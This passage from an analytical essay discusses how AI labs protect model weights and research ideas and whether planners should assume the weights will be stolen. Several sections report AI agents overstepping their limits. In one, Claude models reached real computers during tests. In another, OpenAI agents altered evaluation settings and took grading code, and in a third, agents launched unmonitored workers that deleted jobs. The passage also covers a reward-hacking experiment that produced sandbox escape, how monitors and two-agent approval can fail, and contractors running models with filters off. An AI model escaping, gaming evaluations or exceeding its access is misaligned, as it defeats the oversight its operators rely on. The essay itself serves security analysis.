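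Such a device is probably several years away. Companies that work on tamper resistance estimate that protection against states alone will take 18 months to four years to develop. A secure weight module would still give answers, so it could not by itself prevent distillation.

### Anthropic's hardening programme

Few labs have publicly described how they put such controls in place, but Anthropic does so in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early April, the company began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its model Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI programs on a scale its access controls had not been built for.

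Several of the changes follow from assuming breach. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customers' data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments where it runs its work, and expanded monitoring of individual machines.

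Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated out of training work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its previous job, and most had done so by early summer.

The changes address weaknesses that real intruders have exploited, and reassigning staff suggests that Anthropic took them seriously. But the company doesn't say how many accounts lost access, and it gives no test results. The time its red team needed to reach the weights before and after the programme would be better evidence.

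Anthropic admits that the programme also missed some security evaluations, especially those run by third parties. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during such tests, in an environment run by an outside company. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told they had none. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. The programme had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as a single layer of defence, and when that failed, nothing else blocked the traffic or stopped the test.

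### AI agents as intruders

In those tests, the model acted as the intruder. Labs now let AI agents write code and operate internal systems. These agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, and they may already have the access that a human attacker would spend weeks trying to get. An outsider could hijack an agent with deceptive instructions, or the agent could cause harm on its own while pursuing a task.

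In OpenAI's account of 19 July 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that November in *AI #195*, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, using work that other agents had already done. They altered evaluation settings and took private grading code. This code is worth far less than weights, but the agents reached it as a human intruder would, by moving from systems they were supposed to use to systems they were not.

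An experiment by Anthropic suggests one way such behaviour can arise. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack the company's simulated systems. Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same simulations. The results are evidence of what faulty training can produce, but only indirect evidence about the agents that labs use every day.

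Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any other powerful insider, who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. The Next Web reported that Nadella also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in a task. A lab that takes this approach doesn't have to determine an agent's goals. It can consider what any insider with the same access could do and limit that access accordingly.

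The comparison with a human insider is imperfect, though. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents can combine an insider's access with an outsider's scale, running thousands of attempts in parallel. They may not need instructions from an outside controller, so blocking outbound traffic would not necessarily interrupt them. But they can't plug in a drive or follow someone through a secure door without human help. A lab that worries about agents should rely heavily on egress limits, because an agent that can't persuade a person to carry the weights out has to send them over the network.

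Two-party approval also works less well when both parties are agents. Two people usually bring different knowledge to a decision, but agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and the same deceptive text may fool both. If each agent misses 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the second agent instead misses 80% of the requests the first missed, 8% get past both. Gekker and colleagues recommend human review, hardware limits or mathematical proof for the most important decisions. They also recommend short-lived identities that give each agent only the privileges its current task requires.

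The check on outgoing answers has a similar weakness. Rinberg and colleagues note that it offers no protection if the model itself reveals the weights, because it confirms only that the text is what the model would have written.

Anthropic now uses an automated monitor in its higher-risk tests and training. In the tests, when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and listed a model copying itself out of the company as one possible route. That assessment concerned an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't establish how risky the agents of late 2026 are.

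### Proposals for SL5

RAND's top level, SL5, is designed to defend against the most capable state attackers and makes the same controls much stricter. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the lab is using them to serve customers. Everyone who enters the room is supervised, and the rules on moving data prevent even authorised people from taking much of it out. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.

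In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The hardest problem is serving the public, since a model can't answer customers from a completely isolated network. In 2025 Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a lab could run a model for users at SL5 at all.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year programme, led by the White House, to find out. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's study, argues that companies will not pay for this level of security themselves, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that spent much more on security than its rivals would fall behind.

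Several of the proposals extend controls that labs already use. Everyone, including insiders, would access weights only through vetted interfaces that limit how much data can pass, and the most flexible access would be restricted to isolated networks. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. Commercial red teams can't legally or practically imitate all of these methods.

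The government would also build small pilot data centres that could run models but not do their main training. If those worked, it would build full-scale secure facilities costing tens of billions of dollars, which it would own and run with private partners. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry, has a similar aim. In May 2025 it wanted American labs to be able to adopt SL5 within three years.

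Nevo and Thiergart both describe the goal as "optionality". The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, so research would not have to slow down in the meantime. This is a sensible way to deal with long construction times, but the option loses much of its value if labs use it late. Nevo suggests that the pilot data centres could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out after training to be especially sensitive. Moving a model into one would protect it from then on, but anyone who had copied it during training would still have the copy.

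### Why ideas are harder to confine than weights

An intruder may also want the lab's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the valuable part "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. Such improvements have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year.

Almost every control on weights depends on the weights being a large file in a few known places, whereas an idea may be only a few lines long. A one-kilobyte description would take a thousandth of a second to send under a limit of one megabyte a second, and an employee could memorise it. The idea may also exist in code, design documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who uses it, so there is no single copy to lock up. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even the central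 idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Some ideas are easier to protect than others. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal through conversation, and outsiders can't detect certain training tricks from a model's behaviour. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

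Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which applies segmentation to people by dividing research so that each person knows only the part they need. At the second of their five levels, a team avoids sharing sensitive work with colleagues who don't need it. At the third, the lab formally defines compartments and its computers enforce them. At the fourth, it encrypts each compartment separately, so that a spy who gets hired should learn about only one area. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers also can't work remotely, their travel is restricted, and they might live on site.

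### What security costs in research speed

Controls on weights mostly take engineering time and computing power. If Anthropic's 150 engineers each spent ten weeks on the programme, that would be about 29 years of work, not counting the researchers who moved or the delays to customer features. That is a lot, but much of the work only has to be done once. Researchers who use a good interface every day may hardly notice that they can no longer download the weights.

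Some protections cause continuing delays, because people have to wait for approvals and isolated systems are harder to repair. At SL5, RAND expects a lab to put security ahead of keeping the service running, for instance by refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

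Confining ideas slows research more, because researchers make progress by combining them. Someone working on training data may need to know what a colleague has learned about model design, but under strict compartmentalisation the two might never speak. Thiergart thinks that compartments as extreme as those in most secret American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She adds that US security clearances take too long, that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that top engineers would refuse to move to a remote site in the desert.

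Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were necessary against the strongest attackers and very expensive. The experts disagreed about whether protecting ideas was worth the expense. A lab can protect its weights and its ideas at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one that protects its weights at the fourth level and its research at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Its researchers could talk fairly freely with one another, at the risk that some of what they said would reach a competitor.

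## The case for assuming that the weights will be stolen

A good enough attacker might defeat every control a lab puts around its weights. Labs and governments planning for a powerful model therefore have to decide how much their plans should depend on the weights not being stolen. One option is to assume theft, but people can mean several things by that, and each calls for different preparations.

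### Four assumptions that sound alike

| Assumption | What somebody who accepts it would do |
|---|---|
| An intruder is in the network | Hunt for the intruder, divide the network and cap outgoing data, since the weights may still be safe |
| Somebody will steal the weights eventually | Try to delay the theft, and avoid long-term plans that collapse once a rival has a copy |
| Somebody has already stolen them | Work out who has the copy and what they can do with it, warn likely targets, and concentrate on protecting the next model |
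| Many actors hold the weights | Plan as if the lab had published the model, and prepare everyone whom its users might attack |

An intruder can spend months in a lab's network without reaching the weights, and an employee with legitimate access can copy them without any network intrusion. One theft also does not necessarily mean that many groups will have the model. An intelligence service that steals it has a good reason not to share it, because doing so would give away the advantage.

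Leaked weights can spread quickly from one holder to thousands. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. Early in March somebody posted the weights online, and after that anyone could download them. Meta had been handing out copies, so this is only weak evidence that closely guarded weights would leak.

"Eventually" needs a time limit to be useful. If a lab has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any given year, and the years are independent, then:

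chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.9^(number of years)

If a lab has a 10% chance each year of having a model's weights stolen, the chance is 41% over five years and 65% over ten, so the lab will probably lose some model's weights eventually. But most plans concern a particular model. If that model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, the chance of losing it in that time is only about 5%. Two people who agree about the yearly risk can therefore seem to disagree about whether theft is likely.

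The usual argument for assuming theft is that labs can't stop a top-tier state attacker now and won't be able to in time to protect the models that matter most. The conclusion is that nobody should adopt a plan that works only while a single lab or country has the model.

### What labs can stop today

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is the level for protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, and protection against state operations starts at SL4. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has looked closely at security in both labs, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

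Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can learn a lot about a company's habits but can't easily check, for example, whether its caps on outgoing data work. Reuters said it could not independently verify the story.

But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the reviews, because Anthropic had published something similar in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name, covers the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic aims its protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that attack with chains of previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer currently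 meets the standard needed to defend against these two groups.

A company that sells AI models has little to gain from exaggerating its own weakness, so this is strong evidence about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's competitors, whose internal systems Anthropic presumably can't inspect. Anthropic also lists ten controls on its weights, including two-party approval and limits on outgoing data. But it removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the list describes its practice.

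The exclusion of insiders could cover many people. Anthropic's policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. On one reading, this includes hundreds of people, some of them at other companies, since labs run their models on cloud providers' machines. Others reply that almost nobody at those providers has authorised access to the weights. A planner who assumes breach should care more about who can get at the machines than about who has permission, because a spy at a cloud company would act without it.

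In two incidents in 2026, people got further than a lab intended, though neither is good evidence that they could have stolen weights. In September, CBS News reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The work was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

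Three people with a commercial AI model are much closer to the bottom of RAND's scale than to the top. If they can get in, a leading intelligence service almost certainly can. But a lab that assumes breach already expects somebody to get in, and it should have put the weights behind several more barriers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the other incident, in which a few people at Anthropic's data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

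The contractors could use the key to send the model questions, but not to download the model. Once Anthropic had dealt with the key, they had no copy to keep using. The separation between using a model and copying it therefore worked. Anthropic's monitoring worked less well, because the company learned of the misuse from an outsider.

Even if a state could steal the weights, it has to try:

chance of theft = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

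With a 50% chance of a serious attempt in the next year and a 60% chance that it succeeds, the risk of theft is 30%. RAND's top category covers only the few operations a state cares about most, so the risk depends heavily on whether stealing AI weights is one of them.

There are signs that the weights might be stolen. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had been applying for jobs there, and that it expected more of them. Some of these applicants may only want a salary, but RAND's experts thought that a state operation would have a reasonable chance of success if it placed an agent among a company's applicants. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. The labs seem to be taking the threat seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited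 former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees.

AI models are also becoming more valuable to steal. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that states may collect encrypted messages now in the hope of decrypting them later. A government that had stored years of such messages would have an unusually good reason to want a model that could help break the encryption.

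### Whether security can catch up

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has made the best-known case that labs can protect weights even from states. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay published soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, he uses "security doomer" for people who think this is impossible, or possible only by slowing AI research so much that it isn't worthwhile. He concedes that attackers need to succeed only once and that a company that tightens security alone falls behind its competitors. He also expects labs to fail to protect most of their research ideas.

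He thinks narrow interfaces and egress limits can protect weights, because the file is large and almost nobody needs to handle it directly. If this goes well, he writes, several parties will have to approve before any weights leave a data centre. Software and hardware at both ends of every cable will let through only certain kinds of data, and no one will get near the chips without other people watching. Well-funded teams of attackers will repeatedly test these defences. He wants this level of security only for the most sensitive models, and says he has yet to see an argument that it can't be done.

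Brundage supports this with two comparisons. Governments have kept their nuclear weapons from being stolen while keeping them ready to use. The organisations at the root of the internet's encryption system routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. These are good evidence that people can secure something valuable while still using it.

Weights are harder to protect than private keys in one important way. A key can stay inside a small device, while a lab that serves the public may have to load the same weights onto thousands of machines. It is worrying, then, that the group Storm-0558 obtained even a signing key from Microsoft, a rich and experienced company, and used it to forge login tokens.

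Brundage doesn't demand perfection, however. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one:

average cost of a successful theft = cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a state could train a similar model for $5 billion, and each attempt at theft costs $1 billion, the most that RAND allows for a top-priority state operation. If half of such attempts succeed, a theft costs $2 billion on average, much less than training. If fewer than one in five succeed, training is cheaper. A lab might plausibly get the success rate below one in five without making theft impossible. But a state that can't buy enough advanced chips to train the model, or that wants it this year, might pay far more than $5 billion to steal it.

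Anthropic is less optimistic about the direction of travel. Its Risk Report, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises it, gives three reasons why theft is becoming harder to prevent:

- Labs keep adding computing power from different providers, some of whom have weaker security than others.
- AI capabilities are improving faster than defences, so attackers are becoming more sophisticated than labs can reliably stop.
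- Labs are closing off other ways to get at a model's abilities without its safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

Models improved rapidly on AISI's simulated networks during 2026, which supports the claim about capabilities, though defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses.

Labs might also fail to catch up because they choose not to accept the expense and delays of better security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Brundage thinks companies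 can't afford this alone, and wants governments to fund shared research into confidential computing and publicly available designs for secure interfaces.

RAND's experts couldn't agree in 2024 whether any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The dispute is hard to settle because a state that broke into a system would keep quiet about it, so no one can show that a particular system has kept every state out. Famous break-ins also don't establish that a careful defender would fail, because most of the victims had made ordinary mistakes, such as keeping old keys and passwords in use.

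Models that can do most of an AI lab's research are an obvious candidate for the strongest protection, since whoever held one could use it to build better models. Anthropic says it plans to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, meant to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, by the time its models double the pace of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company's weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3", an Anthropic standard that does not cover state attackers.

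His commentary also gives scores from CoBench, which tests how well models diagnose the causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic has kept for internal use, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff.

Two scores are not enough to predict when models that can replace researchers will arrive. The estimates for reaching SL5 and for building tamper-resistant hardware run from 18 months to four years. If such models arrive by 2028, the strongest protections will probably be too late for the first of them. If they take until the mid-2030s, Brundage's plan has a good chance of being ready. The claim that security won't catch up in time therefore depends partly on how fast AI progresses, and people who expect slow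 progress have less reason to accept it.

### Losing the lead without losing the file

Even if a lab keeps its weights perfectly safe, other labs may develop models that are just as capable. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Rivals can catch up by doing their own research or by training their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

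To distil a model, a competitor opens accounts as an ordinary customer, sends many requests and saves the exchanges. It then trains its own model to produce similar responses. Transcripts of long tasks are especially useful because they may show how the stronger model broke a problem down and how it responded to setbacks. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if somebody collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them improves on demanding tests of coding, hacking or biology. A competitor with 200 accounts would need only 50 transcripts from each to reach 10,000, which could easily pass for normal use.

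Labs can make transcripts less informative to anyone trying to copy a model. Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's private reasoning instead of the full text. For its model Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase the comments that Fable 5 writes between actions, shortening those that are between 50 and 500 tokens long. Customers can still follow what is happening, but a copier has less to learn from.

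To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, and as of July it was using them only for Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described misuse of Claude that the company had detected since December 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate the models' capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) named Moonshot and DeepSeek among them. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it isn't neutral,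 but it has the account records.

Brundage expects that a distilled copy, trained on another model's answers, won't be good enough for some purposes, and that an attacker will still want the weights. Many people suspected DeepSeek of training its R1 model partly on answers from OpenAI's o1. Brundage said he hadn't seen this conclusively shown, and that R1 was in any case weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

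Distillation is a good reason not to plan on a long monopoly. But a distilled model may match the original at writing code and fall well short at other tasks, so distillation is a much weaker reason to plan as though a rival already had the same model.

It also doesn't help an attacker who wants a model that the lab hasn't released. Outsiders can't query Model 2, so they can't collect its answers unless they get into Anthropic's systems. If labs increasingly keep their most capable models for internal use, theft may become the only quick way to obtain them. These are also the models that a lab or government would most like to own exclusively.

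A theft would damage some plans more than others. When Anthropic concluded that its Mythos models were a large advance in hacking ability, it held them back from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access so that they can secure important software. The project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. It depends on defenders having the model before attackers do. Somebody who stole the weights halfway through could search for flaws that nobody had yet repaired, but couldn't exploit the ones already repaired.

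A plan to release nothing and rely on other people not knowing about the flaws would have no such protection. The argument for assuming theft counts most heavily against that kind of plan, and less against one that uses a temporary lead to build something lasting.

### No confirmed theft so far

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The articles about the Financial Times report in December 2026 concern labs' exposure to theft, and none alleges that a theft has taken place. Anyone who assumes that the weights have already been stolen should be able to explain why there is no publicly confirmed case.

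A successful spy has every reason to hide the theft, and the lab might not notice it. How much the silence is worth depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Imagine a person who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that somebody has stolen a particular model. If half of all such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of news should reduce the estimate to about 18%:

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

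If only one theft in ten would have become public, the estimate barely moves, from 30% to 28%.

Labs' past behaviour suggests that news of a breach can take a long time to emerge. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covers one case. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not announce it, and the public learned of it from press reports in July 2024. The hacker took information about the company's technology from an internal discussion forum but did not reach the systems that hold its models.

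Anthropic's Risk Report gives further reasons to doubt detection. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used, as well as the logging of what those filters would have caught. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and none of them were under automated monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many other jobs. Copying a file would not have deleted anything, so a theft might have gone unnoticed.

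Anthropic was also slow to notice the open internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz points out that the access affected 141,006 runs, and that the company found the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

These lapses concern tests, contractors and an employee's agents. The controls on the weights themselves may be much better, and a transfer of two terabytes is easier to spot than a missing log entry. A thief might also reveal the theft by using the model. If a company with much less computing power suddenly offered a product that made the same unusual mistakes as Claude, people would suspect theft. An intelligence service that used its copy only for its own analysis would be much harder to catch.

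Silence about a theft is decent evidence that many actors don't hold the weights, since thousands of people rarely keep a secret for long, but it is only weak evidence that no state does. Neither point supports treating a past theft as a fact. Somebody who does so might decide to stop guarding a model that nobody has copied.

### Choosing a plan without knowing

A planner only needs to estimate how likely the weights are to be stolen and how much would go wrong if they were. For example, the planner might be choosing between two plans for a new model. Plan A depends on nobody else having the model. Plan B spends some of the same money and time preparing for others to have it, so it achieves less if the weights stay safe but loses much less if they are stolen.

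| Plan | Weights stay safe | Weights stolen | Average at a 50% risk | Average at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | −5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4.8 |

If p is the chance of theft, the averages are:

Plan A = 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

Plan B = 6(1 − p) + 0p = 6 − 6p

The plans are equally good when 10 − 30p = 6 − 6p, or p = 1/6. Plan B is better if the chance of theft is higher than that. A planner who thinks the weights have an 80% chance of staying safe would still do better by preparing for theft.

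Better security helps under either plan. Cutting the risk of theft from 50% to 20% raises plan A's average by 9 and plan B's by 1.8. A security programme that costs 1 unit is therefore worthwhile even under plan B, which already prepares for theft, but one that costs 3 is worthwhile only under plan A. Very good security can also make plan A the better choice. At a 10% risk, plan A averages 7 and plan B averages 5.4.

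A planner can prepare for theft as thoroughly as if it were certain and still use an honest estimate of its probability, such as 30%, when deciding what to spend on preventing it. Assuming theft for planning purposes is not a reason to set p = 1 in these formulas. Doing so still selects plan B, which may well be right, but it also makes every security measure look worthless, because no measure can prevent a theft that is certain to happen.

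The choice also depends on how long the model will be important. The chance of theft passes one in six if the yearly risk is above about 31% for a model that will be important for six months, or above about 9% for one that will be important for two years. Even if Brundage is right that labs can make theft difficult, plan B could still be the better choice for a model with a long useful life.

The answer also depends on how much the preparations help. If a theft under plan B caused a loss of 10 instead of 0, plan B would be better only when the risk was above 29%. Preparations that seem sound but wouldn't limit the damage are a reason to put more weight on prevention.

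Managers might still use the assumption as an excuse. A lab that tells its board or the government that theft is inevitable can use that claim to explain both low spending on security and any theft that follows. This is tempting because much of the harm would fall on other people. When a lab says it is preparing for theft, the best safeguard is to ask it for the same evidence as any other lab, such as how long outside attackers needed to reach its weights this year and last.

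## Where stolen weights differ from a breached network

Much of what an intruder gains in a network is temporary. Responders can cancel stolen passwords, rebuild infected machines and use what they have learned to stop the next attack. A lab whose model weights are stolen can do less of this, although it has some advantages over the victim of an ordinary breach.

| Property | After a network breach | After a theft of weights | Does assume breach transfer? |
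|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The owner cancels stolen passwords and keys | Nobody can cancel the copy | No |
| Recovery | Staff rebuild machines and fix the flaw | Many people have to defend against many uses | In part |
| Detection | The intruder leaves traces while active | The copy is elsewhere and the original is unchanged | In part, until the file has left |
| Learning | Real intrusions and exercises are frequent | There are no confirmed cases to study | In part |
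| Loss | The victim usually bears a large share | Outsiders may bear most of it | In part, if planners count outsiders' losses |
| Hardware | A thief can use most stolen data on any computer | A thief needs specialised chips | In part, since chips limit only the scale of use |
| Value over time | Some stolen data stays sensitive for decades | A model's advantage shrinks as others catch up | Yes |
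| Size and access | Valuable files are often small and widely used | The file is huge and few people need to read it | Yes |

### Cancelling a stolen secret

Revocation means making a stolen secret useless by cancelling or replacing it. In 2011 the security company RSA had to do this on a large scale. It sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new number every 30 to 60 seconds. To log in, an employee typed her username, her password and the number on her token, and a server checked the number.

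In March of that year RSA disclosed that intruders had taken "information relating to the SecurID technology". It wouldn't say exactly what they had taken, but anyone who could calculate a token's numbers no longer needed the token. In May, intruders used the stolen information to break into the network of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA offered replacements on 6 June, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011). Customers had about 40 million tokens, and replacing them all would have cost about $52 million, at an analyst's estimate of $1.30 each.

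Lockheed Martin replaced 45,000 tokens and reset every user's password, as Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reported. RSA's parent company spent $66 million on new tokens and on monitoring transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. Once a customer had switched, the thieves could no longer use what they knew about its old tokens. But RSA didn't offer replacements until about three months after it disclosed the theft, and one security supplier told eWeek that RSA should have replaced the tokens immediately.

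The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, had no such remedy in 2015. Intruders had stolen records from background investigations, affecting 21.5 million people. That September, OPM (2015) said they had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, up from its earlier count of about 1.1 million. Fortune (2015) pointed out that people can easily change passwords but not fingerprints. OPM offered free protection against identity theft and set up a group of experts to study how the prints might be misused. It said the scope for misuse was limited but could change as technology evolved.

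The fingerprints could identify an intelligence officer working abroad under an alias, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *OPM*. Officers missing from the database were also at risk. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by the head of the research group Palisade, explains that the CIA kept its records elsewhere, so an officer posing as a diplomat stood out by not appearing in OPM's files. The US could not cancel the stolen data, so it reportedly had to withdraw officers from several countries.

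An owner can revoke a stolen password or token because it works only when a system the owner controls accepts it. Stolen weights run on the thief's own computers without anybody's permission, so the owner can't make them stop working.

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but not a stolen copy. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. If somebody had stolen the weights beforehand, the stolen copies would have kept running after paying customers lost access.

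### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. He also wanted correspondents to be able to change the key whenever they liked. Cryptographers still work this way. Anyone can read the standards for the main ciphers, and users keep only their keys secret.

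A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Any random 32 bytes will work, so replacing a key takes almost no effort. Two terabytes of weights are more than 60 billion times larger, and only the specific numbers that training produced are useful. To replace them, the lab would have to train another model, and the thief's copy would still work.

Using a cryptographic key also reveals much less about it than using a model reveals about its weights. Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that after decades of trial and error, cryptographers know a key can sign or decrypt 100 million times without anyone extracting it. Nobody can offer the same assurance about a model. Researchers have recovered whole chunks of one OpenAI model's weights just by sending it queries. Those chunks are far from a working copy, but they show that a model's public interface can leak some of its weights.

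Encryption lets a lab partly apply Kerckhoffs's principle. If a thief copies an encrypted weight file without its key, the lab only has to keep the 32-byte key secret. The lab can then encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one, which makes the stolen file permanently useless unless someone breaks the cipher.

Revoking access to stolen weights only works if the thief never gets the old encryption key or a decrypted copy, and a server normally has to decrypt weights to use them. Revocation therefore fails for weights that a thief can already run. It still works for the logins, API keys and encryption keys that guard the weights, so a lab has good reason to replace these at the first sign of an intruder, before knowing whether the intruder has reached the weights.

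### What would count as a patch

Owners who can't disable a stolen weapon may still be able to protect its targets. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools that appear to have come from the NSA. In April 2017 it published a large batch that included EternalBlue, a program that exploits a flaw in Windows.

An exploit doesn't work on a computer that no longer has the flaw. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before EternalBlue became public. The WannaCry ransomware still used the exploit to spread around the world on 12 May. The US and British governments later attributed the attack to North Korea. Microsoft acknowledged in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that many computers were still vulnerable two months after the patch came out.

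England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the victims. Its technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation*, WannaCry still affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Officials estimated that the NHS had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and properly managed firewalls would also have protected them. A researcher limited the damage by finding and activating a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more machines.

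On 27 June, 15 weeks after the patch, the GRU used EternalBlue in a more destructive program called NotPetya. The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)* describes how it got into many Ukrainian businesses through an update to their tax software. NotPetya also collected login credentials from infected machines and used them to reach others, so it could take over patched computers too.

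With a stolen exploit, defenders at least knew which flaw to fix. An attacker can use a stolen general-purpose model to look for new flaws, and for purposes other than hacking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts malicious uses into crime using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Defenders would need different measures against each of these.

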